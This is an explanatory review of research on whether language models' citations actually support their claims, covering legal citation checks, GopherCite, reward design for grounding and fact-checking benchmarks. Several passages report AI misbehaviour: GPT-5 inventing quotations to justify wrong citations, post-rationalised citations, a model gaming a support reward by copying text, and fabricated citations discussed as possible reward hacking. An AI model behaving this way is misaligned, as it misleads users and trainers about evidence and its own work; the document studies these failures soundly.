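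The model also rejected sentences from one system much more often than from another. Malaviya and colleagues ran it on sentences that experts had already judged fully supported, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. It accepted about 78% of those from a system that searched Google first and then wrote its answer from the results, but about 24% of those from a system that wrote first and looked for sources afterwards. This automatic score would therefore show a large difference in citation quality between the two systems that the experts didn't see in these sentences.

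Some of the errors come from checking each source separately. In one case, a sentence named two signs visible on an X-ray and cited a different source for each. The experts accepted the sentence, but the model didn't. The AIS definition lets several passages support a sentence together, so the experts were right.

Another example is less clear. A system wrote that baking soda or calcium carbonate will raise the pH of acidic water. The source mentioned baking soda and said that alkalis in general raise the pH, but didn't mention calcium carbonate. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators not to assume anything beyond the text, so they might well have rejected the sentence, as the model did. Some of the missing 62% may come from disagreement about how strict to be. That would also help explain why further training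 on the experts' own judgements raised recall to 0.91 while precision fell only to 0.82.

### The right case and the wrong page

Large language models can also check whether a source supports a claim. The user gives the model the claim and the cited text, and asks for a yes or no with a reason. These models can identify calcium carbonate as an alkali, but they make the different mistake of accepting a source because it is about the right subject.

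In *Is this Citation on Point?*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Verma (2026) tested this on American legal citations. These often name a page as well as a case, as in "500 U.S. at 105". Verma took real citations from court opinions and from briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit, and corrupted some of them. The easy version replaced the case with an unrelated one. A harder version, possible only for the opinions, used a different case that the same opinion had already cited. The hardest version kept the case and changed only the page. Verma then gave each model the passage and the text at the cited location, and asked whether the citation supported the statement.

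Across fourteen configurations, the models caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74 to 93% of the substitutes from the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs.

In one example, an opinion quotes an earlier decision on a Trump casino as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". The correct page is 364, but Verma changed it to 371, where the court describes competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claiming that the page "explicitly says" an alleged misrepresentation must be considered in context, and supplied a quotation that isn't on the page. It invented similar justifications for roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. Such explanations would mislead a lawyer who reads them to decide whether to trust the verdict.

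Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a passage just because it was on topic. For court opinions, the models then caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also rejected more of the valid citations. He concludes that the models became more sceptical in general and no better at telling good citations from bad. This seems too harsh for at least Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

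The usefulness of such a judge depends on how common the errors are. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13.1% of the valid citations. If a firm ran it on 1,000 citations, 50 of which had the wrong page, it would catch about 30 of the 50 and flag about 124 good ones. A clerk would have to check about 154 citations to find the 30, and about 20 errors would remain among the citations the model accepted. That is still much less work than reading 1,000 pages, as long as nobody treats the accepted citations as verified.

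The true catch rates may be somewhat higher, because a changed page sometimes supports the statement by chance. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88% of the time.

### Citations in research reports

Web pages are harder to check than court opinions because they vary more in length and format. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as deep research agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations. Their program extracts each sentence and its citation from a report and downloads the cited page. A language model then judges whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the sentence.

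For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported only 39 to 77% of the sentences. Onweller and colleagues call this last figure "factual accuracy", but a sentence scores zero whether the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. A model with a score of 39% has not necessarily written a report in which 61% of the sentences are false. (Metrics that search beyond the cited page come closer to measuring truth.)

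Part of the gap may come from how the program assigns citations. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. Writers often use citations this way, but a linking remark or a piece of common knowledge can then count as a failure.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only checked a few links for that would not notice the decline. The researchers suspect that a model with a lot of material mixes up which fact came from which page.

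In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, several of the same researchers measured how often the judge is wrong. They built a report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, such as calling a Taylor series a finite sum when it is infinite. Eight language models then judged 624 pairs of claims and citations. The models rejected about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the crudest. But they also rejected between 18% (the most lenient model) and 47% (the strictest) of the claims that the cited page did support.

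Errors on that scale could change the results in *Cited but Not Verified*. If a report's sources support 80% of its sentences and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of those, the measured score is 56%, plus any unsupported sentences the judge wrongly accepts. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, so it may make fewer errors. The error rates also come from a single report full of deliberate mistakes, and ordinary reports may be easier or harder to judge.

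The legal study found judges that accept too many claims, and the study of planted errors found judges that reject too many. The difference probably lies in the mistakes they had to find. A false word planted in a claim contradicts the page, and a model that compares the two will usually detect the contradiction. When the page number is wrong, the claim is still sensible and the page is about the same lawsuit, so the judge has to detect that the page lacks support for the claim. Real reports contain both kinds of mistake, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular report.

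### Whether the model used its source

Suppose a system answers that Harrison was 25 and cites the correct Wikipedia paragraph. The answer passes the "according to" test, but the model may have learned Harrison's age in training and found the paragraph afterwards. The test can't show whether the model relied on the source, because the answer and the citation are the same either way.

Changing the birth year in the paragraph to 1944 can show whether the model relies on it. A model that does should now answer 24, while a model that works from memory will still answer 25 and may cite the paragraph anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar condition for reliance, which is that the model should change either its answer or the way it got there if somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document. In this case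 the model that relies on its source gives the false answer, so reliance, like support, doesn't guarantee truth.

They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. The opposite is post-rationalisation, their term for settling on an answer and then finding a document to fit it.

To look for this habit, they had Command R+ answer questions using Wikipedia passages. Cohere trained this model to give answers with citations. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", usually two to four word fragments long. They added it to the end of another document that did not otherwise support the answer, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it had presumably matched the words without using any information in the document.

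The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages apparently count only the reruns in which the model repeated the same phrase, which happened 63 to 70% of the time.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This is how often the model cited a passage because of a planted phrase in the worst of three conditions, not the share of its ordinary citations that are decorative. The experiment also can't show where the answer came from. Command R+ writes its answer first without citations and then again with them, so it could have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and attached an extra citation wherever the words appeared. In that case, the model would have cited carelessly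 but not answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require examining the model's internal states. They tested one model on one set of questions, and they call for wider tests.

A more visible failure is a correct answer with a citation that points to the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (May 2026) tests for this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents. A model scores on a question only if it answers correctly and marks the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence. The best of 20 models scored 76.0 out of 100. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citation also had to be right. If both scores were simple percentages of questions, about a third of its correct answers would have had the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* calls this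 attribution hallucination, and *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) measures it as the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence.

These models did not necessarily answer from memory. The benchmark's creators removed documents one at a time to check that a model couldn't answer without them, which makes memory a less likely explanation. A model may instead read the right table and then mark the wrong area of the page, but that can't explain every case, because many models don't find the right page. The Decoder reports that the strongest freely available model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, found it just under 58% of the time.

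If a cited page is reliable and supports the answer, a reader who opens it has a reason to believe the answer, however the model arrived at it. But a model that decides on its answer before searching can choose pages that agree with it, so the fact that it found a supporting page is weak evidence. The same concern applies when developers train a model to produce answers that a judge will accept as supported, because this rewards the model for finding pages that agree with its answer but not for looking for pages that contradict it.

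## GopherCite and supported answers that were false

GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is an early example of a model trained to give answers that a judge will accept as supported. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe training it to back each answer with an exact quotation. They also had people rate one set of its answers once for support and once for truth, and the results differed widely.

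### How the system answers a question

GopherCite is a further-trained version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The system sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged and takes the top results. The model then works through the results in turn to draft many answers, each drawing on a single page.

Every draft contains a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, separated by special marks. The model can write anything in the claim. After the mark that opens a quotation, a filter allows only words that continue a passage from the retrieved pages. The filter was a prototype, so the researchers also penalised misquotation during training. This design prevents invented quotations like GPT-5's in Verma's legal test, but the model can still select a misleading passage.

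### Training on people's judgements

No suitable examples of this format existed, so the researchers showed Gopher a few, had it generate tens of thousands more, and paid people to pick out the good ones. They trained the model briefly on about 5,000 of these. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one they preferred. They also marked an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

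The researchers used 33,242 comparisons to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. They built 5,817 of these comparisons from FEVER's claims instead of collecting new ratings. The reward model receives the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, because the raters didn't see the rest either. If the next sentence on the page contradicts the quotation, the reward model's score stays the same.

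The system can draft 16 or 64 answers and show the user the one with the highest score, a method called reranking. It can also reply "I don't know" if even the best draft scores below a chosen threshold. The researchers can also use the score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters found 80% of the answers to the factual questions and 67% of the explanations both plausible and supported. The figure was 83.5% for the reference answers that came with the factual questions. Reranking, which means choosing the best of several drafts, helped most. On the factual questions, a single draft passed about 50% of the time before reinforcement learning and 61% after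 it, but the best of 64 drafts passed 80% of the time even without reinforcement learning.

When the system declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. The score predicts what raters will approve, so the system declines questions for which it has no convincing quotation, and these aren't always the ones it is likely to get wrong.

### The TruthfulQA test

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite false answers, often by touching on a superstition or common misconception. One is what happens if you smash a mirror, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may well answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

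GopherCite answered these questions with the best of 16 drafts, without reinforcement learning. In one task, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether the answer was plausible and supported, as before. In the other, they saw the answer alone, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and judged whether it was truthful and informative. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "I have no comment" qualifies. It counts as informative if it offers possibly relevant information, even if that information is false. Raters judged the original Gopher's answers for truth in the same way.

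| | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without search or citations | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Even if every truthful answer from GopherCite was also supported and plausible, 36.9% of all its answers passed the support test but failed the truth test. This means at least 62% of the answers that passed the support test were not truthful. The rate would be much lower for ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to be difficult in this way.

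GopherCite scores lower than Gopher on truthfulness in the table mostly because it gave fewer answers that were truthful but uninformative, such as refusals and irrelevant facts. These made up about 9.8% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed. GopherCite mostly gave false answers where Gopher had given uninformative ones, so the share of answers that were informative but false rose from 61.0% to 74.7%, which would leave a user worse off in that respect.

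The comparison can't isolate the effect of citing sources, because the two systems differ in other ways. Gopher worked from a short prompt, with no search results, extra training or reranking. The researchers had trained GopherCite to always answer, and its option to decline was evidently off, since 96.9% of its answers were informative. Turning that option on would have raised the truthfulness score, because "I don't know" counts as truthful. But it would have removed the answers with unconvincing quotations first and left many of the false answers that were well supported.

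### Wings and burning houses

When asked in the test what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel in which firemen burn banned books and the houses where people hide them. Raters marked both answers plausible and supported, but not true.

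Neither page contains an error. Red Bull does use that slogan, and Montag does burn houses in the novel. The answers are false because they don't say that one claim is a slogan and the other comes from a novel. In the toaster hoax, by contrast, the Wikipedia article itself was wrong.

A strict judge should have rejected both answers for lack of support. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, a reader can't affirm that "according to the page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings", because the page only reports this as an advertising claim. So some of the gap between 59.3% and 22.2% comes from lenient rating, though Menick and colleagues don't report how much. Better support checking would remove that part of the gap.

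The leniency is surprising because GopherCite's raters, unlike annotators applying Rashkin and colleagues' test, had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. But they were also told to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct" and not to look anything up, and they saw each page's title without its web address.

The raters' comments suggest that they knew the wings weren't literal and accepted the answer anyway. The researchers' examples for checking rating quality had not included slogans or fiction, and they think more attention to such cases could narrow the gap. Raters did reject some jokes. GopherCite quoted a humorous article to explain the lines on a person's palm, answering "It means you are a heartless pig", and raters marked the answer neither plausible nor supported.

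### Truths with nothing to quote

Menick and colleagues describe a problem that better instructions would not solve. A system that must quote a source can only give answers that somebody has written down, and people seldom publish denials of absurd claims. If no page in the search results says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote to support that answer.

The question about firemen shows the problem more clearly than the one about Red Bull, since a page about the drink presumably mentions caffeine, and "caffeine" would be a true answer with a quotation to support it. Firemen actually treat a house with controversial books like any other house, but hardly anyone would bother to write that. One of the 16 drafts might have this true answer and a quotation about firefighting that doesn't mention books. Another might have the answer "burn them" and a quotation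 from the page about the novel, which mentions firemen, books and houses. The second looks better supported, so the reward model is likely to score it higher and reranking will select it. If the researchers then apply reinforcement learning, the model will produce more answers of that kind.

A question about a popular myth can be easier to answer correctly than one about an absurd idea that few people believe, because someone is more likely to have written an article debunking the myth. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth.

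Some ordinary facts are also impossible to support with a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Proving this from sources would take a list of every president's occupations. Another example is "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", which follows from the text of Wikipedia but appears nowhere in it. Menick and colleagues suggest letting models argue from common sense as well as quote sources. A second model could look for a counterexample to the claim about presidents, and the claim would stand if the model found none. They propose using the same kind of debate to challenge cherry-picked quotations, such as one from a study that other researchers have failed to replicate.

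### Why a list of trusted sources is not enough

GopherCite takes whatever pages Google returns. Menick and colleagues argue that letting it quote only from an approved list of sites would not fully solve the problem of unreliable sources, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and no list would cover every claim that users ask about. Deciding which sources are reliable is also difficult. A list would not have prevented the answers about Red Bull and firemen either, since both pages were accurate.

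A more flexible method is to keep all the sources but label each one with its reliability. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how fact-checking models use such labels by swapping "high" and "low" without changing the evidence. The swap changed 4 to 23% of confident verdicts for models from the Qwen3 family and up to 50% for Veri-R1, a claim-checking model trained by other researchers. In one case, the claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's own website. When both labels went from high to low, the verdict changed from "supports" to "not enough information".

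Su and colleagues count this as a mistake because, they argue, the verdict should depend on the text, and the label should affect only how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence. That is right if the verdict is about whether the sources support the claim. If it is about whether the claim is true, it is reasonable to withhold judgement when the only sources are unreliable. Su and colleagues accept that a system could follow this policy, so they separately count reversals between "supports" and "refutes", which made up 13 to 40% of the changed verdicts in their main test. Most of the reversals they examined in one model happened when every trusted source became untrusted at once, but a source being untrusted is no reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

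Training can unintentionally make models more sensitive to the labels. Su and colleagues briefly trained the larger Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and citations, without mentioning reliability. The share of verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. In the training data, the evidence refuted every claim that had a low-trust source, so the model could have learned to associate the two. But reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", which are easier to defend.

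The labels can also be wrong or out of date, as Su and colleagues point out, and an attacker might change them. A model that relies on them heavily will repeat those errors.

### Rewarding support since 2022

*EvidenceRL* (2026) traces the practice of rewarding models for citations back to GopherCite and WebGPT, a similar system from OpenAI. Newer systems can run many searches for one question, and developers often use language models instead of human raters to compute the reward. The question the judge answers has changed less. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains deep research agents, the judge receives a statement and a snippet from the cited document and decides whether the snippet supports the statement. Its instructions describe full support as the two being "almost identical".

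A model can satisfy that description by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how a reward for support encourages this. Suppose the reward is the share of sentences in an answer that a checker finds supported. Then

reward = support rate of the model's own sentences + share of sentences copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of its own)

Suppose 80% of the sentences a model writes itself are supported, compared with 95% of the sentences it copies. If it copies 40% of the sentences in an answer, its average reward is 0.86. Copying 70% raises the average to 0.905, although the model has become no better at writing supported sentences itself.

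Pham and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on such a reward. On one set of questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. The proportion of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A measure of how often the answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. They then designed a reward that gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add information beyond the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the sentences the models wrote themselves and a 46% increase in the number of those sentences that were supported.

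This makes answers more useful, but as Pham and colleagues note, a copied sentence "inherits its source's reliability". So does a supported sentence in the model's own words.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward that comes closer to measuring truth. Their checker splits an answer into claims and verifies them with its own Google searches, so the model can't choose the evidence, though it can still choose what to talk about. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and added many correct facts about immigration law.

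Their final reward therefore has three terms:

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × Q

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the checker accepts. Q is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third discourages answers like the one about Wildes. On average, the share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower in the trained model's answers than in the original model's. The trained model's answers also contained 23% more facts and were no less helpful overall. A false claim would still count as a fact if the search results repeated it.

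When trainers know the right answer, they can reward correctness directly, which improves the answers but can make the stated reasons worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that training a medical model only on correct answers raised the share of justifications without support in the evidence from 16.5% to 31.8%. Making the reward depend on support as well cut that share to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy, though the paper cautions that its support check, an entailment model, may fail to detect an omitted caveat. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly found that search agents often reached the right answer through reasoning that didn't match the evidence they had retrieved.

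*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a separate reward for refusing when the evidence is insufficient. A model trained this way can refuse instead of answering "wings" when it finds nothing better to quote, but the user still doesn't get the true answer.

Rewarding support may also do little to improve a research agent. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent mainly on checklists that a language model writes for each question after searching the web. They added a reward for citations that support the claims, but when they continued one training run with and without this reward, performance was about the same. They also tested the agent on 47 expert questions about genetic diseases and scored support separately from the final answer. The agent was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini on support, but those systems recovered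 more of the facts the experts expected.

If nobody checks the citations, a reward can favour answers that only look well sourced. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared language models before and after the later training that turns them into assistants. Invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for sources raised the rate sharply only in the models with the later training. A scoring program that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated those models' answers higher 86% of the time. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, since the models may just be following an instruction to provide citations. GopherCite's filter rules out invented quotations, and most current research agents cite pages they have retrieved.

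The assumption that the sources are right has lasted longer. *SOAR* (2026) trains search agents to keep their claims consistent with the evidence they retrieve, and relies mainly on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which it treats as a high-quality source. It leaves deliberate misinformation and conflicting web pages to future work. Shao and colleagues, whose agent searches the live web, warn that such systems may cite selectively and make plausible but incorrect claims.

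## Real-world fact-checking when counter-evidence is missing

GopherCite had no text to quote for true claims that nobody had written down. Professional fact-checkers have a similar problem with new rumours, because at first there may be no published text that contradicts them. They deal with this by investigating where a claim came from, which a support checker doesn't do.

### How fact-checkers refute a claim

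After choosing a claim, a fact-checker first looks for its origin and the claimant's sources. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) cites a journalist who considers "How do you know that?" the central question of verification. If the claimant relied on a document, such as a law, the fact-checker reads the original rather than a summary. Fact-checkers may also trace a claim across several platforms, consult experts and write to people who might know. Some of their information comes from e-mails or paywalled pages, which an ordinary search would not return.

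PolitiFact, for example, checked a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. A search for contrary text would have found nothing, because nobody had any reason to announce that vaccine production would spare sharks. So the fact-checkers looked for the reasoning behind the claim. Manufacturers do get a substance called squalene from sharks, but the claimant also assumed that COVID-19 vaccines needed it. The fact-checkers found that this assumption was false and rejected the claim because it depended on it, without proving that no sharks would die.

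A support checker that retrieved a page about squalene would probably return "not enough information", since the page neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The page helps refute the claim only if the claimant is known to have relied on squalene. This requires what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for the claim.

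Refuting a claim that misrepresents a real document also requires a guarantee that the claim is based on that document. One claim said that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. The claimant had misread tax legislation that contains no such plan but doesn't rule one out. The legislation is therefore evidence against the claim only if the claimant got the idea from it. Another claim said that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was against gas extraction. Both kinds of protest could have taken place, so an article about the gas protest refutes the claim only if it describes the same event.

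Showing that a claimant had a bad reason is weaker than showing that the claim is false. The difference hardly matters for the shark claim, because nobody would believe something so specific and surprising without a reason. It matters more for the study's claim that 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate. The fact-checkers found no comparable official statistics and rejected the claim because it relied on a decade-old report from USAID, the American aid agency. An old report is a poor basis for a current figure, but the true figure might still have been close to 55%.

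### How often contrary text exists

To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from the American site Snopes, and read the full fact-checking article for each. They set aside 25 that a text-based program could not be expected to handle, such as claims about doctored photographs, and sorted the remaining 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

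| What the fact-checkers did | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's evidence or reasoning did not establish the claim | 35 | 47% |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Traced the claim to a source without credibility, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

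The standard pipeline searches for text that contradicts the claim, so even with perfect retrieval and a perfect entailment model, it could have refuted only 20 of the 75 claims. For the other 55 (73%), the fact-checkers used other methods, and in 49 cases they needed a source guarantee.

Some of the 20 claims were easy to refute. A checker can refute the claim that Florida governor Ron DeSantis was never asked about the coronavirus by finding one interview in which he was. Others would be hard for a program to refute. For Donald Trump's claim that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until he announced his candidacy, a checker has to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

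Glockner and colleagues argue that better retrieval won't solve the problem for a program that works only from the wording of a claim. To use the article about the gas protest, the program has to establish that the article and the claim describe the same event. But they differ on what the protest was for, so the program could match them only if it had already determined that the claim was wrong. People avoid this circularity by using context, for example by following a video back to the person who first posted it.

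The 73% applies to claims that two American organisations thought worth refuting, and the figure may be different for false claims in general. Assigning one main strategy to each article also takes some judgement, although two of the researchers agreed on nine of ten claims in a pilot. Even if the researchers had misclassified ten of the 55, contrary evidence would still have been missing or unused for most of the claims.

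### Evidence that leaks from the fact-check

Once fact-checkers publish an article refuting a claim, later searches can find it. This makes it easy to build a misleading test for fact-checking programs. If researchers collect old claims and search the web for evidence, the results will include the fact-checkers' verdicts, which did not exist when the claims were new.

Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for the evidence in a realistic dataset. It must be sufficient for a person to justify the verdict, and it must not be leaked, meaning that it must not contain information that became available only after somebody had verified the claim. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, six had no real-world false claims, because researchers or players of a game had made the false claims up, or because the claims were rewritten user queries. The other ten had real false claims, but none met both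 requirements. Two had sufficient evidence that was leaked, five had unleaked evidence that was insufficient, and three had evidence that was both leaked and insufficient.

One of the ten used the passages that Snopes writers had quoted in their articles. Annotators who read these passages without the articles found that 45.5% neither supported nor refuted the claim. Although most of the claims were false, more of the remaining passages supported the claims than refuted them. This fits how fact-checkers work, since an article often quotes the claim, similar rumours and the document that the claimant misread.

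The researchers then examined MultiFC, a large dataset with verdicts from 26 fact-checking organisations and evidence from Google searches. They searched the evidence for web addresses of fact-checking sites and giveaway words such as "hoax", and found at least one match for about 70% of the 16,244 false claims. Some leaks were indirect. For the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group, the evidence included a Pinterest page that called the story fake news.

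A manual check of the method found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims it had flagged and 32 of 100 it had not. These figures suggest that about 77% of the false claims had leaked evidence. Of the 100 unflagged claims, only five had contrary evidence and no leak. Another 40 had evidence that supported the false claim, in most cases because the evidence was also misinformation.

To test whether programs use the leaks, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict verdicts. On the PolitiFact claims, it was right about 52% of the time when given the claim and the evidence, and about 51% when given only the evidence, so it could hardly have been comparing the claim with the evidence. When given both, it scored 59% on claims with leaked evidence and 26% on the rest.

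Those two groups of claims might differ in other ways, so the researchers also tested the model on claims that had both kinds of evidence, showing it one kind at a time. On PolitiFact claims, the model did much better with leaked evidence. On Snopes claims, its overall score barely changed, but leaked evidence made it more likely to answer "false", which was already the most common Snopes verdict.

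Earlier fact-checks can still be useful evidence. Schlichtkrull points out that researchers treat using them as cheating, but that it works very well in practice because misleading claims keep coming back. He suggests that AI agents should consult a database of earlier fact-checks. A program that recognises old rumours is useful as long as nobody assumes its score shows how well it will do on new ones.

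### AVeriTeC

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to meet both requirements in *AVeriTeC*, using 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. An annotator read each claim's published fact-check, broke its reasoning into questions, answered each one from a web page, and gave a verdict. A second annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they still differed, the researchers dropped the claim. This procedure directly tests whether the evidence is sufficient, but it also removes some of the hardest claims.

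To prevent leaks, the researchers did not allow the fact-check itself as evidence and gave annotators a search tool that showed only pages from before the date of the claim. They describe this protection as approximate. Google sometimes misdates pages, and when annotators couldn't date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. In one part of the dataset, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

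Annotators give each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. Annotators gave this verdict to a November 2020 statement that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. They had found figures showing that total emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tons in 2007 to 6,472 million tons in 2017, and an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions rose 3.4% in 2018.

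A support checker given only the figures for 2007 and 2017 would accept the claim. The annotators were right to include the later rise, but their verdict is debatable because even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would still have been about 9% lower than in 2007. A second group of annotators repeated the work for 100 claims and, judging by the agreement score, reached the original verdict about 71% of the time.

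The annotators' questions contain some information from the fact-check even when the answers don't, because the annotators already knew which line of enquiry had worked. The researchers tested the effect on 20 claims. Google searches based on the claim and on questions written by a program found useful evidence for nine of them, compared with 16 when the annotators' questions were used. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report that searching for the claim alone was enough for only six. Twenty claims is a small sample, but the pattern fits the shark case, where the claim doesn't mention squalene and a searcher has to think of asking why vaccines would need sharks.

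### What the competition scores measure

Like FEVER's score, the AVeriTeC score requires adequate evidence as well as the right verdict. But the same fact may appear on many pages of the open web, so the original AVeriTeC score compared the wording of a program's questions and answers with the annotators'. It rated the match from 0 to 1 and gave no credit below 0.25.

Scoring evidence by how closely its wording matches reference evidence can penalise good evidence. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator recorded the country's rank in Africa and another recorded its consumption per person in litres. Both answers are reasonable, but they share few words. When two groups of annotators worked on the same claims, the average match score between their evidence was 0.22, below the threshold for credit.

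*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with 21 entries. The winning program scored 63%, against 11% for the organisers' baseline. It did much better on refuted claims (73%) and supported claims (64%) than on claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence (19%) or not enough evidence (12%).

People's ratings of a sample of the evidence had almost no correlation with the automatic evidence score. One program scored well because its wording was similar to the annotators', even though its figures contradicted theirs. Most teams searched a collection of pages supplied by the organisers, who had added the annotators' evidence to it. That is easier than searching the whole web, where the evidence may not exist.

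This competition also had a leak. Because of a date-format error, the page collections for some of the newer test claims included later pages, including fact-checks of those claims. The winner scored 64% on the newer claims and 61% on the older ones. But one team that used Google instead of the supplied pages also did slightly better on the newer claims, so those claims may have been easier. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt that the error greatly affected the ranking, and have since released a corrected collection.

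For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to freely available models that could run on a single graphics processor and check a claim in a minute on average. They also replaced the comparison of wording with a language model that splits the annotators' evidence into separate facts and checks how many the program found. The new method agreed better with human ratings than the old one, with a correlation of about 0.4. The best of seven systems scored 33.17%, about half the previous year's best score, but the two aren't comparable because the claims, the scoring and the permitted models had all changed. No system scored above 10% on claims with conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

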